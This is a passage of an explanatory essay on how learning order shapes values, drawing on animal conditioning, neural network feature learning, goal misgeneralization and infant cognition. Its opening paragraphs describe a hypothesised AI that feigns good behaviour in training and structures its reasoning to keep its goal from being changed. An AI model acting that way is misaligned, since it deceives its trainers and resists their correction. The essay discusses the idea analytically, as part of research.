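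Katja Grace, another AI researcher, pointed out a further problem to Carlsmith. If a model whose goal is paperclips behaves well in order to get them later, a model whose goal is staples would behave just as well. The reward therefore doesn't keep the goal on paperclips, and other influences on the weights could change it to staples. A model that foresaw this would have less reason to behave well for the sake of paperclips.

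A model could also try to arrange its thinking so that changing its goal would make it perform worse, which would lead training to leave the goal alone. Carlsmith doubts that this would work for systems that aren't wildly superhuman. He finds it more plausible that goals would change a little but survive well enough to be worth protecting. Similarly, an animal-rights activist who took a job on a factory farm to earn money for the cause might become less sensitive to the animals there but still donate the money. Carlsmith put the chance that standard methods would produce scheming of this kind at about 25%, assuming the AI was goal-directed and sophisticated enough. Wheaton's figure was less than 1%.

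To protect a goal from being changed by training, a learner must have that goal and understand training. A pretrained language model may have learned a great deal about training before its first reward but have no lasting goal to protect. If so, the first values that reward produces could matter more than anything the model learned beforehand, and trainers would have little time to correct a bad value.

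### How to measure path dependence in values

Hubinger proposed a test in *Sticky goals* (2022). Researchers would first train an agent to build diamond houses in one area of Minecraft. Then they would keep it out of that area and reward it for collecting diamonds, with regular breaks in which it received no reward and could act freely. If it went back to building houses during the breaks, the original goal would have survived, and collecting diamonds would have been a means to it.

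One reader was willing to bet against this at 10 to 1, expecting the agent to ignore the houses more than 90% of the time. Another pointed out that the agent might forget everything, so the researchers would also have to show that it had kept some of its earlier skills. A third expected the test to fail because such an agent wouldn't be good enough at reasoning about means and ends.

This would test whether an early goal lasts, but every agent would get its lessons in the same order. To measure the effect of order, researchers would have to give the same lessons in different orders. Some robots could first learn to predict videos of diamonds and glass, then receive rewards for approaching diamonds in a room without glass. Others could receive the rewards first and the videos afterwards. Each group would need many robots with different random starting weights. All of them would then go through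 the same final training, so that the last lesson before the test was the same for everyone. From time to time, the researchers would let each robot choose between a diamond and a brighter piece of glass, without rewarding either choice. A simple measure would be

path dependence = difference between the groups' averages ÷ typical difference between robots in the same group

Suppose the robots that saw the videos first chose the diamond 90% of the time and the others chose it 50% of the time, while robots in the same group typically differed by 10 percentage points. The 40-point gap between the groups would then be 4 times the typical difference within a group. If that ratio fell close to zero during the final training, the training would have overridden the effect of the order.

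The final training should be run both with and without glass, because only the glass can correct an early attraction to shininess. Another version with a small share of predictable grading mistakes would test Wentworth's objection, since both groups might then drift towards whatever the graders tend to reward.

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* suggests another check: pushing a network's weights part of the way towards the other outcome, then continuing training. If both outcomes are stable, the network should return to its old behaviour after a small push and switch permanently after a large one.

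With a language model, the researchers would have to invent a concept or remove every trace of an existing one from the pretraining text. Otherwise, both groups would have the concept before their first reward.

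## What happens to a concept that arrives after reward has begun

Psychologists who study conditioning met a version of the robot's problem in the 1960s. They wanted to know what an animal learns about a new signal when an older signal already tells it what is coming. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the most influential answer in 1972. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, explain that earlier theories had compared the reward with what each cue predicted by itself. Rescorla and Wagner compared it with what all the cues predicted together:

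change in a cue's weight = learning rate × (reward − total weight of all the cues present)

A cue is anything the animal can detect, and its weight is how strongly it leads the animal to expect the reward. The learning rate is higher for more noticeable cues and for stronger rewards. Byrnes's thought assessors follow nearly the same rule. In the cracker example, only one concept was active, so there was no total to work out.

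### Shininess first, diamonds later

Suppose the robot learns by this rule, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, and goes to whatever it expects reward from. It can represent "shiny" from the start, but it can't represent "diamond" until it has received 20 rewards. Every rewarded object is a shiny diamond.

The first reward is a complete surprise, so the weight on "shiny" rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1. The second raises it by 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09. Each trial removes a tenth of the remaining surprise, and after 20 trials the weight is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

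"Diamond" now arrives with a weight of zero, and only 0.12 of the reward is still unexpected. Since the two concepts are always active together, each gains half of this, so "diamond" ends near 0.06 and "shiny" near 0.94. If the robot had represented both from the start, each would have ended at 0.5.

The later "diamond" arrives, the smaller its final weight. If it arrives after n rewards, that weight is 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.17 for a delay of 10 trials and less than 0.01 for a delay of 40.

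More training of the same kind will not help, because the robot already predicts its rewards exactly. Any two weights that add up to 1 would do the same, and the order of learning determines which pair the robot ends up with. The difference shows only when someone brings in a piece of glass, for which the robot that learned about diamonds late predicts a reward of 0.94 and the other predicts 0.5.

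Now suppose the engineers add glass to the training, with no reward for approaching it. Only one pair of weights fits both kinds of object: 0 for "shiny" and 1 for "diamond". If diamonds and glass alternate, the weights change as follows:

| Pairs of diamond and glass | "Diamond" learned late: shiny, diamond | Both present from the start: shiny, diamond |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94, 0.06 | 0.50, 0.50 |
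| 10 | 0.46, 0.27 | 0.25, 0.61 |
| 50 | 0.09, 0.85 | 0.05, 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.01, 0.98 | 0.01, 0.99 |

By the end, the order of learning has made almost no difference. But if an engineer stopped after 10 pairs, one robot would still give more weight to shininess and the other would clearly favour diamonds, although both had seen the same 20 objects since the glass arrived.

If glass is rare, the number of pieces of glass matters much more than the total amount of training. Each piece cuts the weight on "shiny" by a tenth. The diamonds that follow bring the total back up to 1, returning half the loss to "shiny" and giving the other half to "diamond". Each piece of glass therefore lowers the weight on "shiny" by a net 5%. If that weight starts at 0.94, "diamond" overtakes "shiny" after 13 pieces, which takes about 1,300 objects if one in a hundred is glass.

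The engineers also have to keep rewarding the robot for diamonds. If they showed it only glass, the weight on "shiny" would fall to zero while the weight on "diamond" stayed at 0.06, and the robot would hardly value anything.

In this model, order matters when the rewarded examples don't separate the target from its proxy, or when training stops before the learner has seen enough examples that do. The model is very simple, with only two concepts, both taken as given. But it makes definite predictions, and psychologists had tested the main one in rats before Rescorla and Wagner wrote down the rule.

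### Blocking in rats

*Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Kamin's paper for a 1967 symposium, describes experiments on hungry rats trained to press a bar for food. While the rats pressed, a noise or a light sometimes came on for three minutes and ended with a brief electric shock. Rats that had learned to expect the shock stopped pressing when the signal began. Kamin measured their fear with a suppression ratio, the number of presses during the signal divided by the total number during the signal and the three minutes before it. A rat that ignores the signal scores 0.50, and a rat that stops completely scores 0.

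One group heard the noise before 16 shocks. For the next eight shocks, the light came on with the noise. When Kamin then presented the light alone, the rats almost ignored it, with a median ratio of 0.45. Rats that had only the eight trials with both signals scored 0.05. The earlier training with noise had blocked the rats from learning about the light, much as "shiny" blocked "diamond". Another group, which had 24 trials with the noise and never saw the light before the test, scored 0.44, so the eight trials with the light had apparently taught the blocked rats next to nothing.

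Kamin also gave a group the same trials in the opposite order, with the eight combined trials first and the 16 noise trials afterwards. These rats scored 0.25 for the light. They were clearly more afraid of it than the blocked group, even though they had last seen it four days earlier and control groups showed that this delay had weakened their fear. By Rescorla and Wagner's rule, the difference should disappear if the two kinds of trial are mixed for long enough, because the shock came whether or not the light was on, but these rats had only 24 trials, in two separate blocks.

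The blocked rats could detect the light and learn from it when it predicted something new. Among 153 rats that had learned about the noise, the median ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.15 the first time the light joined it, so the change briefly made them less afraid. When Kamin stopped giving shocks after the combined signal, rats began treating it differently from the noise alone after a single trial. The light failed to become frightening because the rats already expected the shock.

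Several variations of Kamin's experiment fit the rule. When he ended the noise training early, the rats learned something about the light, as the robot does when "diamond" arrives after 10 trials instead of 20. Removing the rats' fear of the noise before the combined trials prevented blocking, but removing it afterwards did not make them fear the light, just as showing the robot only glass does not change what it has learned about "diamond".

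Raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the light was added also largely prevented blocking, and the rats scored 0.14. Engineers could try something similar by doubling the robot's reward as soon as it learns to recognise diamonds. Because 1.12 of the new reward would be unexpected, "diamond" would end with a weight of 0.56, but the weight of "shiny" would also rise, to 1.44.

Blocking held up for decades in different species and tasks, but its reliability is now in dispute. Maes and colleagues failed to produce it in any of 15 experiments with rats and mice. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, attributes the failures to their methods. In three experiments, even the control animals showed no fear of the added signal, so there was no learning to block. In ten others, both signals were sounds, so the animals may have applied what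 they had learned about one to the other. Maes and colleagues also averaged results over up to ten test trials without a shock, and any difference between the groups would shrink over those trials. They replied that leaving out the three weakest experiments did not change their result.

The objections to the three experiments whose controls showed no fear seem hard to answer. But the point about similar signals makes the robot's case less certain, because "shiny" and "diamond" both describe how an object looks. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning*, a 2025 study, notes that three recent theories predict little or no blocking between similar signals. The study found no blocking when adults learned to navigate a virtual pool by its landmarks. Similarity may again be the reason, since all the landmarks were visual. People may also have built a mental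 map of the whole scene, which would include a new landmark whether or not they needed it.

### Rats that learned a maze for nothing

The idea of a mental map comes from Edward Tolman, whose best-known experiment is also the best animal evidence for teaching concepts first. In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. As Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* describes, the third group did as well on day 12 as the rats that had always found food. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without reward and began to use it once there was food to find.

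This fits the availability claim well. The rats already represented the maze when the food arrived, so one meal could affect their choices along the whole route. But the two fed groups ended up performing about equally well. Learning the maze first made the reward work faster, and there is no sign that it changed what the rats came to want. It could not easily have changed that, because the experiment gave them no competing goal to learn by mistake.

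Recent work disagrees about whether language models learn in this way. *Latent learning* (2025) argues that AI systems mostly don't. They take in information only as far as it is relevant to their training task, and later use it only when something in the current task cues it. For example, a model that has learned a fact stated in one direction often can't use it in the other (the reversal curse). The paper points out that models do much better when the relevant information is in their context, and suggests giving them something like human episodic memory so that they can retrieve past experiences when they need them.

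*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports the first explicit evidence that language models can improve at a task by exploring without rewards. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because a model could get better at a task by exploring it and still fail to reuse what it learned for another purpose.

The second kind of failure is more serious for anyone who wants to teach concepts before rewards. Suppose a language model was trained on a lot of text about honesty, but a customer's question about a refund doesn't activate its concept of honesty. Rewarding an honest answer would then strengthen whatever else was active.

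### When familiarity slows learning

The rule "teach the concept thoroughly, then reward it" has a bigger problem in animals, because unrewarded experience of a cue can make it harder to learn about later. Lubow and Moore discovered this effect, which psychologists call latent inhibition, in 1959. They repeatedly showed sheep and goats a signal that led to nothing, then used it to warn of an event that made the animals lift a leg. The animals took longer to respond to the familiar signal than to a new one. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, a 2026 review, gives the example of a squirrel that has heard the wind in the leaves many times. If a hawk's approach later makes the same sound, the squirrel will probably be slow to learn that the sound matters.

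Rescorla and Wagner's rule doesn't predict this. When a cue with zero weight is followed by no reward, its weight changes by 0.1 × (0 − 0) = 0, so the experience should leave the animal unchanged. Something must lower the learning rate for that cue. Wagner later proposed that the surroundings come to predict the cue, so the animal processes it less fully when it appears. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed that animals stop attending to cues that add nothing to what the rest of the scene already predicts. Wagner predicted that the effect weakens when the rewards come in a different place from the earlier exposure, and several experiments support this. He also predicted that time spent in the original place without the cue should weaken the effect, but Pearce and Bouton report mixed results for that prediction.

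Latent inhibition could spoil a concept-first plan. Suppose it affects the robot, so that seeing diamonds for weeks without reward cuts its learning rate for "diamond" from 0.1 to 0.02. When the rewards begin, the engineers happen to put every diamond on a blue cushion that the robot has never seen. Two cues that always appear together divide the reward in proportion to their learning rates, so, leaving shininess aside, "blue cushion" gets 0.83 and "diamond" only 0.17. The robot therefore mostly learns to look for cushions, even though it knows far more about diamonds.

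But exposure can also help an animal tell similar things apart, an effect called perceptual learning. Pearce and Bouton describe one theory that explains this effect by the same process. If the engineers show the robot both diamonds and glass, it sees shininess twice as often as anything peculiar to diamonds, so "shiny" loses more of its learning rate. Suppose the rate falls to 0.02 for "shiny" and 0.05 for "diamond". When the robot is later rewarded for approaching diamonds, "diamond" gets 0.71 of the weight and "shiny" gets 0.29, even without any unrewarded trials with glass. The other objects the engineers show could therefore matter more than whether they show diamonds before reward begins.

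Ordinary exposure to a cue slows later learning about it. Studies from 2025 suggest that the learner's age and the kind of exposure both affect the outcome. *Adolescent male and female rats show enhanced latent inhibition of conditioned fear* found that the slowing was stronger in adolescent rats than in adults. In earlier animal experiments, a cue that kept appearing alongside one new stimulus after another could become a signal that nothing would happen, and then counteract other signals. Liberal, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) tested for this stronger effect in people in *Inhibitory properties of a latent inhibitor after its compound preexposure*.

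Latent inhibition is evidence against a general law that concepts should come before rewards, but engineers who train networks have less reason to worry about it than animal trainers do, because an ordinary artificial network doesn't have it built in. Under Williams's rule, familiarity with an input doesn't lower its learning rate.

### Features that starve other features

A concept can arrive late even if engineers don't delay it, because a learner can pick up one concept faster than another from the same examples. Pavlov had noticed that when dogs learned about a strong and a weak signal together, they later responded only to the strong one. Kamin reproduced this effect, called overshadowing, by pairing the light with a much quieter noise. After eight trials with both, rats scored 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. Kamin suggested that the rats learned about the light first, and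 that this then blocked them from learning about the noise. To test this, Kamin kept the noise just as quiet but used a stronger shock, which makes rats learn quickly about any signal. The rats then showed almost complete fear of both signals.

Researchers found the same competition in artificial networks many years later, and *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named it gradient starvation. In its analysis, every example contained one feature, and only some contained a second. The network soon learned to answer accurately using the common feature, which left little error from which to learn the rarer one.

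Most classifiers learn from a loss whose gradient on each example is proportional to 1 minus the probability they assigned to the right answer. Suppose a network classifies objects as valuable, again with a learning rate of 0.1, and every valuable object is both shiny and a diamond. If only "shiny" is available at first, its weight reaches 3 after about 220 examples, and the network then assigns 95% probability to the right answer. If "diamond" becomes available at that point, both weights grow by the same amount on each further example, but by less and less as training continues. "Diamond" needs about 650 further examples to reach a weight of 1 and about 40,000 to reach 3, by which time "shiny" is at 6. Unlike in Rescorla and Wagner's model, the late concept's weight never stops growing, but training will often end while it is still much smaller than the early concept's.

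*Gradient Starvation* (2020) showed that a small change in the data can produce this. A network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the task required both coordinates, the network learned to use both. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the groups, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training it for longer didn't help, and neither did several standard methods for preventing networks from relying too heavily on a few features. Turner's diamond story depends on this kind of starvation to keep later concepts from displacing "diamond".

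The order of learning can affect how a network represents features even when it learns all of them. Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several features of the same input. One was easy to compute, and a harder one depended on how four binary values combined. Once the networks could report all the features, some took up much more of the internal activity than others. These tended to be features that were simpler, more common or learned earlier.

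Simple features are usually learned first, so it was unclear how much of the bias came from the order of learning. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a test in which training began with the hard feature. This narrowed the gap between the two features but didn't remove it. One possible reason the gap remained is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several different ways, whereas the natural ways of representing a simple one are nearly equivalent.

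These networks answered correctly about every feature, so a larger share of the activity didn't make a feature more influential in their answers. But if a network represents "shiny" more strongly because it learned it first, Williams's rule would give "shiny" more credit than "diamond" for each later reward, even though the network could recognise both perfectly before the reward began. The experiments didn't test this, because the networks received no reward afterwards. The bias could also mislead engineers who look inside a network for the concept that guides its behaviour, since the concept that stands out most may be the one it learned earliest.

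### The coin at the end of the level

Hubinger's example of the agent that learned to go right instead of seeking the coin is a well-known case of a proxy that received most of the credit for the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2021) reports the experiment, which used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to avoid enemies and obstacles on the way to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin from the far right to random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

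It is less clear whether the agent cared about the coin at all. Di Langosco and colleagues found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored the coin would, which would be consistent with a small leftover weight like the 0.06 on "diamond". *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right. The paper points out that the agent was also better than the program at avoiding monsters and lava, which could account for the whole difference. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in plain view below. Given these results, any attraction to the coin must have been very weak.

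Moving the coin during training had a much larger effect. As Di Langosco and colleagues placed it randomly in more of the levels, the agent became more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that the coin didn't have to move far, since an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them wherever they were. These levels play the same role as the glass in the robot's room, because they make "go right" a worse guide to the reward than "get the coin".

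None of these experiments taught an agent to recognise coins before rewarding it, so they don't show that the agents ended up following "go right" because they learned it first. Going right may be a simpler rule, which a network would have followed whatever the order of learning. An early stage in which the agent only predicted the next frame of the game would help to separate the two explanations, as long as the coin's position varied between videos.

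*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied the choice of training levels instead, using games such as one in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. The researchers varied how many training levels distinguished the real goal (the cheese) from the proxy (the corner). They also compared ordinary training with methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that goes to the corner does worst when the cheese is somewhere else, so these methods show it more of those levels. Agents that learned the wrong goal pursued it competently. On levels that distinguished the two goals, they scored well on the proxy, even though the researchers had never used it as a reward. In the robot's room, a method like this would present the glass more often for as long as the robot kept approaching it, so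 the 13 pieces that "diamond" needs to overtake "shiny" would arrive much sooner.

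## What infants represent before they are taught

If a concept that appears late gets little credit for a reward, it matters which concepts a child starts with. Engineers can withhold a robot's rewards until it has watched enough videos, but a baby gets milk and warmth within hours of birth, so only a newborn's concepts come before nearly every reward. With older infants, psychologists can at least ask whether a concept appears too early for a particular kind of reward to have taught it. For example, a three-month-old can't yet reach out and pick things up, so if she already understands what other people are doing when they reach, she can't have learned it from her own success.

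### Looking and reaching

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists time how long they look. In a typical experiment, an infant watches one scene repeatedly until she loses interest, a process called habituation. The researchers then show her new scenes and compare how long she looks at each. A longer look suggests that she can tell the new scene from the old one, as *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains.

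To test whether infants expect a rule to hold, researchers show them two scenes. One looks much like what the infant has been watching but breaks a rule, such as that two solid objects can't occupy the same space. The other looks less familiar but obeys the rule. An infant who responds only to novelty should look longer at the second scene. If she looks longer at the first, she probably expected the rule to hold. This is an inference, and *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* treats it as one hypothesis about why such events hold infants' attention.

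Other experiments let the infant reach for one of two objects. Reaching is closer to a real choice, but each child usually reaches only once, and that one reach could easily be an accident.

The two methods can give different results. Infants a few months old look longer when a hidden object seems to have vanished, yet until about eight months they usually won't search for a toy covered with a cloth. Like the robot that learned about diamonds from videos, these infants count as having a concept of a hidden object because they use it to make predictions, even though they don't yet use it to guide their movements. Spelke (1994) proposed a similar standard, by which infants know something if they systematically use it to infer what they can't perceive.

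### Spelke's core knowledge

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks that babies start life with a few specialised systems for representing the world, which she calls core knowledge. *Core systems in human cognition* (Kinzler and Spelke, 2007) described four, for objects, agents, numbers and geometrical forms, and suggested a fifth for social partners. *Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) lists six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

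Each system represents only the most general properties of the things it covers. Young infants expect objects to persist and to move on contact, but Spelke (2013) notes that they have no consistent expectations about shadows or piles of sand. The systems work unconsciously, and Spelke thinks adults still use them.

In an early experiment on objects, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod with a block in front of its middle. Once the infants had lost interest, the researchers took the block away and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. If the original rod had stood still, the infants looked equally long at both, so they seemed to have no expectation about what was behind the block. If its visible ends had moved back and forth together, they looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had expected a single rod. In a later version,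 the infants sat in a chair that moved with the rod, so that its image stayed in the same place in their field of view. They still expected a single rod, so they must have been responding to its movement through the room.

Older infants can still fail at tasks that look easier. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck that came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a shoe that did the same on the other side. When the screen came down, the infants were no more surprised to find one object than two. They had noticed the difference between the objects, since they looked longer when a duck and a shoe appeared than when two identical shoes did. But they didn't use it to work out how many objects there were. According to *Why Not Just Features?*, a critique of the usual interpretation of such experiments, most researchers think infants begin to do this at about 12 months.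 A probe would presumably have found the difference between duck and shoe well before then.

*Origins of the Concepts Cause, Cost, and Goal in Prereaching Infants* (Liu, Brooks and Spelke, 2019) reports five experiments on how 152 three-month-olds understood agents' actions. In one, infants repeatedly watched a person reach over a barrier and touch an object, which lit up. The researchers then removed the barrier. Infants looked longer when the person made the same curved movement than when the person reached straight for the object, even though the curved movement was familiar. They seem to have expected people to take the shortest path to a goal. The difference disappeared when the object lit up without the hand touching it, so this expectation depended on seeing the person cause the change.

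By ten months, infants also seem to represent how much someone wants something. After seeing a character go to more trouble to reach one target than another, infants expect it to choose the first when both are equally easy to reach. But core knowledge doesn't include what people usually want. Three-month-olds have to learn each person's goals by watching.

### How children build the concept of seven

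Core knowledge also leaves out many concepts that adults have, including exact numbers. Newborns who hear a string of syllables look longer at a picture with the same number of objects when the numbers compared are 4 and 12, but not when they are 4 and 8. By six months, infants can distinguish numbers that differ by a ratio of two to one. They can also keep track of up to about three individual objects, but neither ability lets them represent exactly seven.

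In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey explains how children learn what number words mean. At around two, a child can often recite "one, two, three, four, five" much as she would a nursery rhyme, but if asked for one toy, she may hand over a fistful. At about two and a half, she gives one toy when asked for one, but still grabs a handful for any other number. She takes several more months to learn "two", then "three". At around three and a half or four, she suddenly seems to understand the whole list and can count out the right number of toys for any word in it.

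On Carey's account, a child first learns the number words as placeholders, which she can recite in order without knowing what they mean. She learns the meanings of the first few by matching them to sets small enough to hold in mind. She then notices that each step along the list goes with one more object, and extends this pattern to the rest of the words.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a truly new concept. If learning means testing hypotheses, he reasoned, a child must already be able to represent "exactly seven" before she can test whether the word "seven" means that. His argument resembles the availability claim but applies to all learning. Carey replies that the child can first learn the word's place in a list, which then helps her build the concept.

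Critics have found gaps in the last step. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the Boot to the Bootstrap*, pointed out that a child's experience with small sets also fits other number systems, including one that runs out and starts again. Something else must lead the child to the right system, just as the robot needed a sapphire to separate diamonds from shiny things. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does Learning to Count Involve a Semantic Induction?*, found that many children who could count out sets didn't know that adding one object to a larger set takes you to the next number word. The final insight may therefore be less sudden than Carey suggests.

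Practising an early concept doesn't always make later ones easier to learn. Spelke reports that preschool games that exercised only the children's rough sense of number did not lastingly improve their mathematics at school.

The experiments suggest an approximate timetable. The ages are those at which researchers have found a concept, and some children may have it earlier.

| Age | What children seem to represent |
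|---|---|
| Birth | Large differences in number, such as 4 against 12 |
| 3 months | That people reach for things efficiently |
| 4 months | That a moving object continues behind whatever hides its middle |
| 6 months | Differences in number of two to one |
| 10 months | That people value what they work harder for |
| 12 months | That a duck and a shoe seen one after the other are two objects |
| 2½ years | Exactly one, as the meaning of "one" |
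| 3½ to 4 years | That counting gives the number of things in a set |

### Helpers and hinderers

Infants may also distinguish people by how they treat others. Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported evidence of this in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007). Infants watched a wooden character with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Sometimes a helper pushed it up from below, and sometimes a hinderer pushed it back down. When the infants then chose between the two, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. In further tests, infants also preferred the helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the hinderer.

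Damian Scarf and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012). In the original show, the climber bounced up and down when it reached the top, and infants might have liked the character that appeared with the bouncing. When Scarf's team changed which events included a bounce, infants chose the character that appeared with it. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against the direction of the climber's gaze. She concluded that infants prefer the helper when they can see the climber looking towards its goal.

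Other laboratories had trouble repeating the finding. In the original version of a similar puppet show about opening a box, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two attempts to replicate that result, neither of which found a reliable preference. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports a repeat of the hill experiment, run with detailed advice from Hamlin, in which half of the 32 infants reached for the helper.

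ManyBabies, a consortium of infant researchers, then ran a much larger test, with Hamlin as senior author. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports results from 37 laboratories, which tested 1,018 infants aged 5½ to 10½ months and analyzed data from 567. After watching the hill scene on video, 49.34% of infants chose the helper. In a control version, characters pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, and 55.85% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

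In 2007, 26 of 28 infants (93%) chose the helper. A preference that strong would have been unmistakable in the ManyBabies data, so the original figure was almost certainly too high, at least for this procedure. The ManyBabies paper leaves open whether the preference is weaker than researchers thought, appears later or does not exist. Michael Frank, the consortium's founder, warned against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong, according to PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?*. Videos may also engage babies less than live puppets do.

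Hamlin later helped lead a study of much younger infants. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, showed five-day-olds two looping cartoons side by side. In one, a ball tried and failed to climb a slope, and a second ball pushed it to the top. In the other, the second ball pushed it to the bottom. The newborns looked at the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1, and 14 of the 18 looked longer at the helping. Another 18 newborns showed no reliable overall preference when the first ball was inert.

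The team repeated the helping experiment with 18 more newborns, and again 14 looked longer at the helping. They couldn't repeat the control, because Geraci was moving to another university and lost access to newborns. The groups were small, and in the first helping experiment the whole difference came from the first of two trials.

The control also removes the ball's failed attempts along with the social meaning, and newborns might like to see an interrupted movement completed. Spelke similarly argues that older infants explore by both looking and reaching, and that a helper may interest them more because it ends a series of failures and frees the climber to do something new. An infant who reaches for the helper may be curious about it without thinking it is good.

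Hamlin told UBC Psychology, in *Kindness counts*, that the newborn study doesn't settle whether morality is inborn, though she thinks it makes inborn morality more likely. On the It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), she discussed how to reconcile the newborn result with the ManyBabies one, and her recent trouble repeating classic findings in the laboratory but not online.

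How researchers measure a preference may explain part of the conflict. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found that 11-month-olds looked more at helpers, and suggested that looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach. The paper also used a ball scene, which may produce a larger effect than the hill scene.

So far there is some evidence that infants look longer at helpers, but little good evidence that they reliably choose them. This would make sense if infants can tell helping from hindering before the difference affects much of what they do. They would then have a concept that reward could strengthen, but not yet much of a value.

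### General learning

Many researchers think Spelke credits newborns with too much inborn knowledge. In *Rethinking Innateness*, Elman, Bates, Johnson and colleagues (1996) distinguished three things that genes might specify: the detailed connections that would hold ready-made concepts, the general layout of the brain, and the timing of its development. They thought genes rarely specify such detailed connections in the cortex. They argued that, given the right layout and timing, ordinary experience could produce most of what looks inborn. Byrnes's idea of a blank cortex is closely related.

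Elman found that a small network learned the grammar of complicated sentences only if it began with simple sentences or with a short memory that gradually lengthened. This seemed to be good evidence that the order of training matters. But Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, couldn't reproduce the advantage, and found that starting with simple sentences could make learning worse.

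General learning might also explain why infants look for hidden objects before they reach for them. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland, Johnson and colleagues (1997) trained a network to predict its visual input as a screen passed in front of an object. The network gradually learned to keep an internal trace of the hidden object, although it had no built-in idea that objects persist. A weak trace was enough to predict that the object would reappear, but reaching needed a stronger one.

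Newer models learn from real video. In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model learned which words tended to accompany which scenes. It matched a word to the correct one of four pictures about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

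Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) used the infant method to test a video model in *Intuitive Physics Understanding Emerges from Self-Supervised Pretraining on Natural Videos*. They trained the model to fill in missing parts of videos, then measured its prediction error on pairs of possible and impossible events. The error was usually higher for the impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Even a version trained on about a week of video did better than chance. The model predicted more abstract features than individual pixels, and models that predicted pixels did much worse, so the design of the learner still mattered.

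These results show that a learner can acquire some of the same abilities without inborn knowledge of objects, but not that babies do it that way. Newly hatched chicks and newborn humans can both perceive a partly hidden object as complete before they have seen the equivalent of a week of video, although the newborns need a particular kind of flickering motion to do so. Spelke could also point out that ten-month-olds ignore the difference between a duck and a shoe when they work out how many objects are behind the screen, whereas a general learner that used whatever predicted best would probably learn quite early that ducks don't turn into shoes.

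The dispute is less clear-cut because some learning could happen before birth. Before a mouse's eyes open, its retina produces waves of activity that resemble what it will later see when it runs forward. Spelke suggests that something similar might prepare infants' brains for solid objects. If so, a newborn's concept of an object would come from a kind of training on examples the brain had generated itself.

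### A baby's first rewards

If Spelke is right, babies already represent objects, agents and social beings when they receive their first rewards. Some preferences may not need reward either. Eleanor Gibson's experiments with a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a sharp drop, show how strong an inborn preference can be. Kittens raised in the dark at first walked onto both sides of the cliff. As their sight improved, they began to avoid the deep side, even though they had walked on it and found it safe. Like a chick's attraction to hen-like shapes, this preference appeared without any reward. A newborn's interest in helping might be another inborn preference, which later rewards could develop into a value.

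However, the foothold would be narrow. Newborns attend as much to a monkey or a sheep that looks straight at them as to a person who does, and core knowledge includes nothing like honesty.

Having the right concepts also doesn't determine which one an infant links to a reward. When a father gives his daughter a bottle, she can represent him as an agent who moves objects or as a social being who engages with her. Spelke thinks young infants see a given movement in only one of these ways, and that they tend not to see people as social beings when those people are handling objects. The milk might then strengthen the baby's interest in what her father does with bottles more than her interest in him, while a cuddle would strengthen her interest in him more.

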